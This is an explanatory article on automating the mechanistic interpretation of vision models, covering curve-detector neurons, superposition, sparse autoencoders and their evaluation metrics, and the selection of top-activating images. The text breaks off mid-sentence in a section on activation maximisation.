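# Automating the Mechanistic Interpretation of Vision Models

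## What automated interpretation of a vision model involves

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what each internal part of a trained neural network responds to and how the parts together produce the output. A vision model is a network that takes images as input, for instance to decide which of a thousand kinds of object a photograph shows. Training sets the millions of numbers inside such a network without specifying what any of them is for, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

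Researchers first interpreted vision models by hand. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in image classifiers, and concluded that a typical neuron has a meaning a person can state. Automated interpretation uses software to pick out parts of a model, gather images that activate them, describe what those images have in common, and test whether the descriptions are accurate.

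### How an image becomes activations

An image reaches a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small grids of weights, known as filters, across its input. At every position the filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. A function called ReLU then turns negative totals into zero. For filter *k* at position *p*:

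$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{\delta} w_{k,c}(\delta)\, x_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $x_c$ is one of the input grids, $\delta$ runs over the cells of the filter (25 of them in a 5×5 filter), $w$ are the weights and $b_k$ is a constant. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel. A layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and the next layer combines all of them. This is how the network builds curves from edges, and wheels or dog heads in still later layers. *Zoom In* takes its examples from InceptionV1, a classifier of this kind trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

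A vision transformer works differently, as Joseph explains in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a March 2024 post written with Neel Nanda. The network cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about its position. It also puts one extra vector at the front, the class token, which does not represent any patch and gathers information from the whole image. Joseph's example has a sequence of 50 vectors, 49 for the patches and one for the class token.

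The sequence then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads working side by side, and each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, 50×50 of them here, then carries information across in proportion to the weights. The MLP transforms each position separately, through a wide hidden layer of neurons. Both add their output to the vector they received, and this running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a plain sum:

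$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\big)$$

where $h_0$ holds the vectors at the start and each term is what one layer added. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much any single layer contributed. After the last block, a classifier reads the class token alone and gives a score for each class.

A unit is any internal part of a vision model that produces one number, its activation, for each image or patch. Units include neurons, channels and directions (weighted sums of all the neurons in a layer). Which kind of unit makes sense depends on where it is in the network. Inside an MLP, a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the single neuron a natural candidate. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual entries, as Barez and colleagues note, so a meaningful quantity there may lie along any direction.

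### Ten neurons by hand

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are an example of manual interpretation. In an early layer, mixed3b, Olah and colleagues found a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. They gave seven arguments for this reading. When they adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation, curves appeared. The ImageNet pictures that activated the neurons most also showed curves. Drawings of curves activated the neurons near the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell as its neighbour's rose.

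The remaining three arguments concern the connections. An earlier, cruder curve detector feeds each of these neurons through a 5×5 grid of weights, and the positive weights trace out the curve. The later neuron therefore activates when the earlier one has found a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Earlier detectors for the opposing orientation connect through negative weights. In the next layers, the neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other things with curves. A set of units and connections that carries out one task is called a circuit. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of the curve circuit in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

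It took a lot of work to support even the modest claim that a neuron detects curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379. Many of the images that activated it most were of clocks, so someone looking only at those images might have called it a clock detector. The team traced the activation back through the previous layer and found that the curves in the images caused it. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images into four groups, from clear curves to curves of the wrong orientation, without seeing the activations.

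The neuron's strong activations coincided with curves, but they are rare. The neuron activates in 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. When the team weighted images by their contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires. That is plausible, since tracing the activations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but the result is less clear-cut than the pictures of curves suggest.

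The team used another neuron, 4a:406, to illustrate that interpretation can involve subjective judgement. It looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with odd extra responses at two other angles, until dataset images showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The team then decided that "tilted circle in three dimensions" was the better description.

### The size of the job

The team expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons but spent months. InceptionV1 has nine main blocks, whose outputs total roughly 5,500 channels based on the layer widths in its published design. At the planned rate of ten a week, one researcher would need 550 weeks, or more than ten years, to study them all. If every ten took three months instead, the work would take about 140 years.

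This partly overstates the problem, because Cammarata and colleagues also wrote that the main function of a family of neurons is usually clear at a glance. At a minute per glance, 5,500 channels would take about 90 hours, which is feasible. The group did catalogue a good part of the network, and *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) sorted the neurons of the network's first five layers into groups. But the checking needed to tell a clock detector from a curve detector does not scale, and newer models make this worse. A vision transformer of the standard "Base" size has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all, which would take about 70 years at ten a week.

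### Units with several meanings

Curve detectors are easier to interpret because each appears to have a single meaning. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property common to all three but found none, since the images they optimised for the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A program that described 4e:55 from the few images that activate it most strongly could easily return "cat faces" and miss the cars. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

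The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern spread over several neurons. For example, a layer with four neurons, A to D, can represent six concepts by giving each a different pair, such as A and B for dogs and A and C for cars. As long as one concept appears at a time, the active pair identifies it, though every neuron responds to three unrelated concepts. The scheme fails when concepts appear together, because different combinations can activate the same neurons. Dogs together with the C-and-D concept activate all four neurons, and so do cars together with the B-and-D concept.

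Olah and colleagues saw something like this in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. A later layer can still separate the two if cars and dogs seldom appear together.

Superposition is a less certain explanation for polysemantic units in general. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Either way, many researchers now take their units from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has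 dimensions, so the units are cleaner but there are many more of them.

### The steps of the pipeline

An automated investigation repeats what the curve researchers did, in roughly this order.

1. Choose the units. People pick a model and a layer; software lists the neurons there or learns other units from the activations.
2. Collect images. Software runs a large set of images through the network and keeps the ones with the highest activations, or generates new images for the purpose.
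3. Write a description. A model that handles both pictures and text turns the images into a phrase.
4. Score the description. Software uses the phrase to predict which fresh images will activate the unit, then compares the prediction with the actual activations.
5. Trace connections. Software estimates which units feed which others, and removes some of them to see what changes.
6. Report. A person or a language model assembles the findings into an account of how the network does the task.

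Software can collect the images, describe them and score the descriptions without human help. By 2020, a public website called OpenAI Microscope could already show optimised images and dataset examples for a neuron within seconds. Automated tracing is less established. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) judged that extracting the circuit for a given task was still an open problem for models that combine images and text, although automated methods existed for language models. Language-model agents can also choose and run a series of such analyses on their own.

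People still set the question, decide what counts as a good answer and draw the conclusions. Barez and colleagues propose a similar workflow in which software extracts, ranks, explains and checks, while human experts define the scope, audit samples and investigate failures. They suggest that experts review a random share of the descriptions, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks flagged. They wrote mostly with language models in mind and did not measure how well this division of labour works. The concern behind the proposal is that each step takes the previous step's output as given, so a wrong description at step 3 can end up stated confidently in the final report.

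### Why language methods do not simply carry over

Many of the methods for steps 3 to 5 came from work on language models. Language and vision models are now often both transformers, and Lin and colleagues found that many techniques extend to multimodal models with moderate adjustments. They also found that interpreting visual representations in human terms requires new methods.

Units in a vision model are harder to describe than units in a language model, partly because images contain no words. If a language model unit activates on the word "blue", the word itself suggests a first description. A vision unit activates on an image patch instead. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

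The same gap affects the logit lens, a technique that feeds a vector from the middle of a network into its output layer to see what the network would predict at that point. A language model predicts from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word pieces. Joseph applied the technique to a vision transformer that could predict only the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It worked surprisingly well on a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, labeling the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, although the model was trained with only one label per image. But it labeled the middle of a green apple as a bagel. The method has to return one of the 1,000 classes, whether or not any of them fits.

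In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used a language model's existing vocabulary to interpret visual information. They joined a vision transformer to the language model, froze both, and trained only a linear map between them, so that visual information has to enter a space the language model already uses.

The other difficulty is working out which parts of the model cause its output. To find the part of a language model that handles a fact about Paris, a researcher can change "Paris" to "Rome", leave every other word alone, and copy activations from one run into the other to see which of them change the answer. Images have no natural equivalent of changing one word. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the outline, fur and shadows all at once, and blanking out the cat leaves a hole unlike anything in the training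 photographs. Rudman's *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes the slow progress on multimodal models to this lack of effective ways to corrupt an image.

Copying activations is still possible. Joseph found a single attention head where changing the class token's entry flipped a prediction from tabby cat to Border collie, but left open whether the head plays the same role in other images. It is also harder to tell which way information flows than in a typical language model, where each word draws only on earlier words, because every patch in a standard vision transformer can draw on every other.

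An advantage specific to vision is that researchers can draw stimuli to their own specifications. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of exact radius and orientation, and some of these simple drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average.

### Does vision need its own field?

Joseph's post argued that interpretability research limited to language will leave a gap, because artificial general intelligence will include multimodal abilities, and that vision researchers lacked the shared tools and concepts that language researchers had. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) later complained in *Prisma* that vision research also lacked frameworks and pre-trained weights, and presented a toolkit to supply them.

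A commenter on the post found it odd to call the spread of mechanistic interpretability to other domains "crucial" when it had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared this to fusion power, where plants will eventually have to be built in many countries, but the obstacle today is getting one to work at all. The commenter still considered vision work a reasonable way to diversify research, and Joseph largely agreed. Their dispute was therefore about priority, and there the objection seems fair. However, it does not show that methods built for language would work on images once perfected.

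Another commenter suggested that some general lessons could be easier to learn from image models, which may be a better reason to study them. Image models are small for what they can do. People also have fewer ready-made names for what is in a picture than for what is in a sentence, so researchers have to deal with features that are useful to the network but have no name.

This matters for automated interpretation because the pipeline produces descriptions in words. If a unit tracks something real that English has no phrase for, the program will still produce a phrase, and it may be fluent. Joseph's reply made a similar point by comparing two vision models, DINO and CLIP. DINO learns from images alone, while CLIP learns from images paired with captions and represents both in one space. Joseph suggested that DINO may have fewer human biases and be harder to interpret for the same reason. Nobody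 had shown that training on captions makes a model easier to interpret, and the post lists a comparison between CLIP and an ordinary vision transformer among its open problems.

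## Choosing the units to explain

An automated pipeline starts from a list of units and explains only those units. They can be single neurons, directions that a researcher looks for, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

Identifying a network's neurons takes no extra work, and two teams studying the same network get the same ones. Choosing neurons as the units to explain assumes that training aligned the network's meaningful quantities with individual neurons. This seems to hold for the curve detectors but fails for a neuron like 4e:55, which responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

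The usual way to find a direction is to train a linear probe. For example, a researcher collects images with and without stripes and fits the weighting of neurons that best separates the two sets. This assumes that the network represents stripes along a single direction. A probe can only find concepts that somebody has thought to label, and it can find a direction that separates the images even if the network doesn't use it.

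SAE features are directions too, but software learns them from the activations without any labels, which is why they suit automation. The assumption behind them is the linear representation hypothesis: an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and each direction stands for something a person could recognise. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the sum as

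$$e \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\, d_k$$

where $e$ is an activation vector of $p$ numbers, the $d_k$ are directions of length 1 and the $z_k$ say how strongly each is present. They attach three conditions. There are many more directions than dimensions ($m \gg p$), any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few $z_k$ differ from zero.

A dictionary could satisfy all three conditions and still consist of directions that people can't interpret, so Chiaburu and colleagues call the conditions necessary at most. They also cite researchers who doubt that every concept is a single direction. The orientation of a curve is a plausible exception, since it varies continuously around a circle. An SAE would have to divide that circle into segments, much as InceptionV1 does with its family of curve neurons.

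### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns the activation $e$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b) + b_{enc}\big)$$

It subtracts a typical activation $b$, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned constant for each feature. The function $\sigma$ then sets many of the results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from what is left:

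$$\hat{e} = W_{dec}\, z + b$$

Column $k$ of $W_{dec}$ is the dictionary entry $d_k$. In the basic version, $\sigma$ is ReLU and training minimises

$$L = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

Other versions enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest activations. BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation by itself. A matching-pursuit SAE picks the best entry, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder.

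Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three entries: (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for wings and (0.6, 0.8) for striped wings. Let $b$ be (1, 1), let the encoder use the same three vectors as its weights, and let $\sigma$ keep only the largest result. For the activation (4, 5):

- Subtracting $b$ gives (3, 4).
- The encoder computes 3 for stripes, 4 for wings and 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5 for striped wings.
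- Keeping the largest gives $z$ = (0, 0, 5).
- The decoder returns 5×(0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4, 5), with no error.

But $z$ = (3, 4, 0) would reproduce the activation just as well, so reconstruction alone can't distinguish one striped wing from stripes plus a wing. The sparsity penalty is 5λ for the single entry and 7λ for the pair, so it favours storing the combination, even if a person would call it two concepts.

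In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list this merging of concepts among the known failures of SAEs. Another is splitting, where one concept is spread over several features. In absorption, a general feature does not activate in some cases that specialised features cover. For example, a "bird" feature might not activate for penguins because a "penguin" feature exists.

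The example also shows why nearly perpendicular entries matter. For the activation (4, 2), keeping only the largest result gives a squared error of 1. Keeping the two largest raises the error to 3.6, because stripes and striped wings overlap and the decoder adds the shared part twice. A trained encoder can learn to compensate for some of this.

### Whole images or patches

In a vision transformer, researchers can train an SAE on the class tokens or on the patches. An SAE trained on class tokens gives one set of feature activations per image, which can show that the image contains stripes but not where they are. An SAE trained on patches gives one set per patch, which is closer to how SAEs work on the words of a text. However, the patch where a feature activates may not contain what caused the activation.

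Prisma, the toolkit from Joseph and colleagues, supports both. It gives researchers a common interface for recording or overwriting activations at any layer of more than 75 image and video models. It also includes over 80 trained SAEs, covering all twelve layers of a CLIP model and a DINO model. The CLIP SAEs include versions trained on class tokens, on patches and on both. Each has 49,152 dictionary entries for vectors of 768 numbers.

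Which version is useful depends on the layer. In the third layer of CLIP, only 2.5% of the features in the basic class-token SAE ever activated, compared with nearly all of them in the last layer. The class token starts out identical for every image, so an SAE has little to find in it in the early layers. For patches, Joseph and colleagues reported the opposite trend, with the share of active features falling from 100% in the first layer to 56% in the last. The decline was uneven, though, as the share was 45% in the second layer and 100% in the second-to-last.

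A bigger problem is how many features activate at once. Joseph and colleagues report more than 500 per patch in CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per token (a word or piece of one) in the small language model GPT-2. One of their explanations is that CLIP has about 50 positions per image, while GPT-2 has 1,024 per text. Dividing CLIP's count by that ratio reduces it to 25. This may account for the difference, but someone trying to explain one patch still has more than 500 active features to deal with.

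Most of Prisma's basic patch SAEs explain 99% of the variance in the activations, but they use between 750 and 1,010 active features to reproduce 768 numbers, which is hardly a simplification. At the one layer where training used a much stronger penalty, an average of 89 features were active and the explained variance fell to 72%. Joseph and colleagues also tried TopK SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active features, and still found polysemantic features.

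### Testing features against human labels

Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features with concepts that people had already labelled. They used CUB, which contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as bill shape and belly pattern, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. They trained SAEs on class tokens from CLIP and from DINOv2, a later DINO model. The dictionaries had 128 to 4,096 entries, and most SAEs kept 32 features active per image.

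The team treated each feature as either on or off and measured its match to an attribute with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of activating images that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature. Because one concept may be split over several features, the team also built groups of up to three features, counting a group as active when any of its members is active. The software picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images that feature covers, and then picks the feature that best matches the remaining images. It stops when adding another feature no longer improves the group's F1.

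Larger dictionaries get more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Groups of features consistently scored higher than single features. On the birds, every kind of SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors, so the vectors contained the information but the SAEs did not isolate much of it. Scores were higher on everyday scenes, where Matryoshka SAEs, using groups of up to ten features, scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline with 256 dictionary entries and 0.40 above it with 2,048.

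A feature can match a label for the wrong reason. The feature that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. To catch such cases, the team used an image generator, Flux2, to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds with one attribute changed, such as a solid breast made spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. The score is

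$$\Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change, from off to on or on to off, in the group matched to the added or removed concept. A good group switches on when its concept appears and off when it disappears.

For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird vectors, label matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the edit score from this second test peaked early and then dropped sharply. On everyday scenes, the edit score eventually fell for three of the four kinds of SAE. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

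That advice may not apply to SAEs trained on much more data. CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, and two kinds of SAE got worse at reconstructing unseen birds as the dictionary grew, which the team attributes to overfitting. The edit score also fell less with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2's bird vectors did best at the largest sizes.

The edits aren't perfect either. Reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed. Feature groups matched to unedited attributes still changed state about 21% of the time on birds and 12% on scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21% seems like a fair amount for edits meant to change only one attribute. Some of these changes may come from the image generator rather than the SAE.

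### Scoring features with a language model

Human labels only cover concepts that somebody annotated. Chiaburu and colleagues instead adapted the autointerpretability score, which researchers first developed for language models. It measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a description of that feature. Their version works on patches:

1. Software divides each image into a 4×4 grid, and an image-captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describes the texture, shapes and colours in every square.
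2. For each feature, the software selects the ten images with the highest average activation.
3. A language model, the explainer, reads the captions from five of these images along with the activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10. It states what the active squares have in common.
4. A simulator, here the same language model, receives that description and the captions from the other five images and five random ones. It predicts the activation in all 160 squares.
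5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

One feature from an SAE trained on bird photographs received the description "green vegetation" and scored 0.76. But the explainer's data included a square of blue sky with an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than a patch of grass. "Background behind the bird" might have been a better description. A description with a high score predicts much of the activation but can still miss part of what the unit responds to.

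The captions carry real information, since the average score for one SAE dropped from 0.35 to about zero when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them. They also ran a user study with 16 valid participants and two features, one for branches and one for water. The participants looked at images instead of captions, described the features and then predicted activations on a three-level scale. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The result is encouraging, but a study of two easily named features can't show that the method would rank hundreds of features as people would.

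The team scored 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset, using up to 200 of the most active features in each. Matching-pursuit SAEs averaged 0.35, basic ReLU SAEs 0.26 and TopK SAEs 0.08. The matching-pursuit versions used 100 of 12,288 features per patch, the TopK versions a fifth of them and the ReLU versions about half. The ReLU versions therefore used roughly 6,000 features to represent a vector of at most 768 numbers, which isn't sparse in any useful sense. Only the matching-pursuit results provide much evidence about whether sparse features are interpretable.

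### Metrics that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated six standard SAE metrics for the same 27 combinations. None correlated strongly with the autointerpretability score. Only three pairs of metrics had a correlation of at least 0.6 in absolute value, and two of those had the opposite sign to the one the researchers expected. For instance, sparser SAEs had dictionaries with more overlap between entries, although the linear representation hypothesis requires both sparse features and little overlap.

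Reconstruction was good in almost all cases, with explained variance between 0.89 and 0.99, but no average autointerpretability score reached 0.5. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the units are interpretable.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the metrics work. The overlap metric reports only the most similar pair of entries, out of about 75 million pairs in a dictionary of this size, so a single duplicate can give the whole dictionary a bad score. Another metric measures how many pairs of features ever activate on the same image. It was 1.0 in 23 of the 27 combinations, which leaves almost no variation to correlate.

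The monosemanticity score has a different problem. The formula Chiaburu and colleagues give for it penalises rare features, however clear they are. It averages the similarity of all image pairs in the dataset, weighting each pair by how strongly both images activate the feature. A feature that activates on 1% of images can therefore score at most about 0.0001, even if those images are identical.

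Whether an SAE is worth using can even depend on the metric. On the final layer of DINOv2 with bird images, SAE features had an average autointerpretability score of 0.35, against 0.28 for the vector's original entries. But the original entries had the higher monosemanticity score, 0.060 against 0.050.

### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE with good scores has learned real features. They first used artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them, using some directions much more often than others. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and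 the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

The team then trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. In a frozen decoder, the dictionary entries are random vectors and only the encoder is trained. In a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature are random. In a soft-frozen decoder, the entries can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

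The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs in one layer of Gemma. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts about Paris intact.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
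| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of soft-frozen features were nearly as accurate as those of fully trained ones, at 0.88 against 0.90. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any given concept by chance.

The evidence for vision is much more limited. Korznikov and colleagues took Prisma's SAEs for four layers of CLIP and compared them by eye with SAEs with random weights. Some trained features looked clearer in two of the layers, but many were ambiguous in the other two.

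The best defense of SAEs starts with the table, where no single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column, and the paper's headline comparisons use the strongest baseline for each metric. Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its entries can move a long way toward meaningful directions. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some perpendicular direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The entry's encoder is also free to learn.

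For vision, the tests by Klotz and colleagues come closest to an answer. When they replaced trained SAEs with untrained ones or random activations, their label-matching score fell clearly and their edit score fell to nearly zero, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. This suggests that training finds something real in CLIP and that some popular metrics can't detect it. However, an entirely untrained SAE is easier to beat than one with a single frozen part, and the stricter test on annotated images is still missing.

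Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and that seems right. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found similar weaknesses in the standard benchmarks for language-model SAEs. At some settings, two of the benchmarks gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained.

### Different runs, different features

An SAE starts training from random weights, and the starting point affects the result. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a paper on this problem, Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Two teams can therefore apply the same method to the same layer and end up with different lists of units.

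One reason SAEs with different random starting points learn different dictionaries may be that good reconstruction is possible near almost any starting point. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, close to its final 86%, while most dictionary entries had barely moved from their random starting directions.

Random starts also make it hard to tell which kind of SAE is better. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma, three times each. On several benchmarks, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Only seven of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from noise, and four of those measured reconstruction.

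Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues developed for large vision models, restrict what a dictionary entry can be. Each entry must be a weighted average of real activations:

$$d_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, e_i, \qquad w_{ki} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_{ki} = 1$$

Entries can't take arbitrary directions, so they can vary less between runs. The same group built a test from collages of distinct objects to check whether each object gets a feature that activates when it is present. Klotz and colleagues note that these collages are visually simpler than real scenes.

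Restricting dictionary entries to averages of activations may exclude some pure concepts, if every activation is a mixture of several concepts. A relaxed version lets entries fall slightly outside the region these averages cover. Stable units also aren't necessarily meaningful. Neurons stay the same between analyses, but many of them are polysemantic. Another way to get stable features is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur, but this multiplies the training compute and may discard rare features that only one run found.

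### What the pipeline inherits

Later steps can't easily repair a poor list of units. If one concept is split over five features, the pipeline may produce five similar descriptions, and removing any one of them may have little effect on the network, so a reader could conclude that the concept doesn't matter to it. If two concepts share a feature, the images that activate it most may show only one of the concepts, or the setting they share, as with the tennis scenes.

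Missing concepts are harder to notice. In the artificial data, SAEs missed most of the rare directions. For the rare attribute "purple underparts" in CUB, none of the four images that most activated the matched features showed it. Because a pipeline describes only the units it receives, a concept that no unit captured will be absent from its report. This is a serious problem for anyone using the report to check whether a model has learned something unusual.

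A convincing description does not show that the unit was a good choice. About 30% of the features in one of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-encoder SAEs had descriptions that scored above 0.7, even though the weights that determine which inputs activate them were random. One safeguard is to run the whole pipeline again on an SAE with frozen random parts. If the second report is as persuasive as the first, the descriptions are not evidence that training found the right units.

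## Collecting images that show what a unit responds to

After choosing its units, a pipeline needs images that show what each one responds to. It can search a dataset for them, optimise them from noise, or use an image generator to produce or edit them. Later steps mostly describe these images, so the descriptions tend to miss anything the images leave out.

### Top-activating images

The simplest method runs every image in a collection, called the probing dataset, through the network. It reduces the unit's activations on each image to one number, such as the maximum or the average across positions, and keeps the few images with the highest values. These images are real photographs, and one pass through the dataset is enough to find them for every unit in the network.

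The highest activations can suggest a narrower concept than the whole range does. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. Suppose a unit responds to the colour red and activates on 1,000 of them:

- 50 show fire engines, with activations that average 8.
- 950 show other red things, such as sofas and tomatoes, with activations that average 4.

Suppose activations in both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The 15th-highest fire engine then has an activation of about 8.5. A sofa would need an activation 4.5 standard deviations above the sofa average to exceed that, which happens for about three sofas in a million. The top 15 images are therefore almost certainly all fire engines, and a person or a program would describe the unit as a fire-engine detector. But fire engines are only 5% of the images that activate this unit and account for about 10% of its total activation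 (400 out of 4,200).

Lowering the cutoff helps, but the result depends on how far it is lowered. With a cutoff of 7, the software would return about 42 fire engines and one other red object, while a cutoff of 5 would return all 50 fire engines and about 150 other objects. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this instability mathematically. For a rare feature, the images above a cutoff tend to cluster just above it, so a small shift in the cutoff can change many of the images collected and make the feature appear to mean something else.

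Sampling from the whole range of activations, as Cammarata did for the curve neuron, avoids the cutoff but brings in weak activations that are harder to interpret. No sampling scheme can reveal a concept missing from the dataset, or separate two things that always appear together in its photographs.

### The highlighted patch

In a vision transformer, a unit has a separate activation for each patch, so software can also highlight where in an image the unit activates most. The highlighted patch may not contain what caused the activation, because attention moves information between patches. By the later layers, the vector at one position can hold mostly information from other patches. For example, if an attention head at a patch of floor puts 90% of its weight on a patch showing pills, most of what it adds to the floor patch is about pills.

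Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give an example of this from CLIP. A feature they call "Despair" had its highest activation on a patch of background floor. The cause was a group of spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and they report that the feature activates only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. Their method for finding the cause has three steps:

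1. Take the feature's activation at one patch as the quantity to explain.
2. Work backwards through the SAE encoder and the transformer, dividing the activation at each step among the inputs that produced it.
3. Assign the resulting shares to the patches of the original image. The map of these shares is the feature's effective receptive field.

To test the maps, Han and colleagues inserted patches from the original image into a blank one, starting with those that had the largest shares. The feature's activation recovered much faster than when they inserted patches in order of activation. The gain was modest for features that activate where their content is. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, so the test shows which patches can restore an activation under unusual conditions. It is still better evidence of a cause than the location of the highest activation.

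They also reviewed the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose highlighted patches did not match the effective receptive field. Before layer 9 they found only a few, all of which activated only on the class token. The share reached about 14% at layer 22. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and the match in the remaining features suggests that the highlighted patch is often a reasonable guide. But when the two don't match, a pipeline that crops each image to the highlighted patch before describing it would describe the wrong part of the image, such as a floor.

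### Images optimised from noise

Activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation, requires no dataset. It starts with an image of random noise. Software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. The goal is the image

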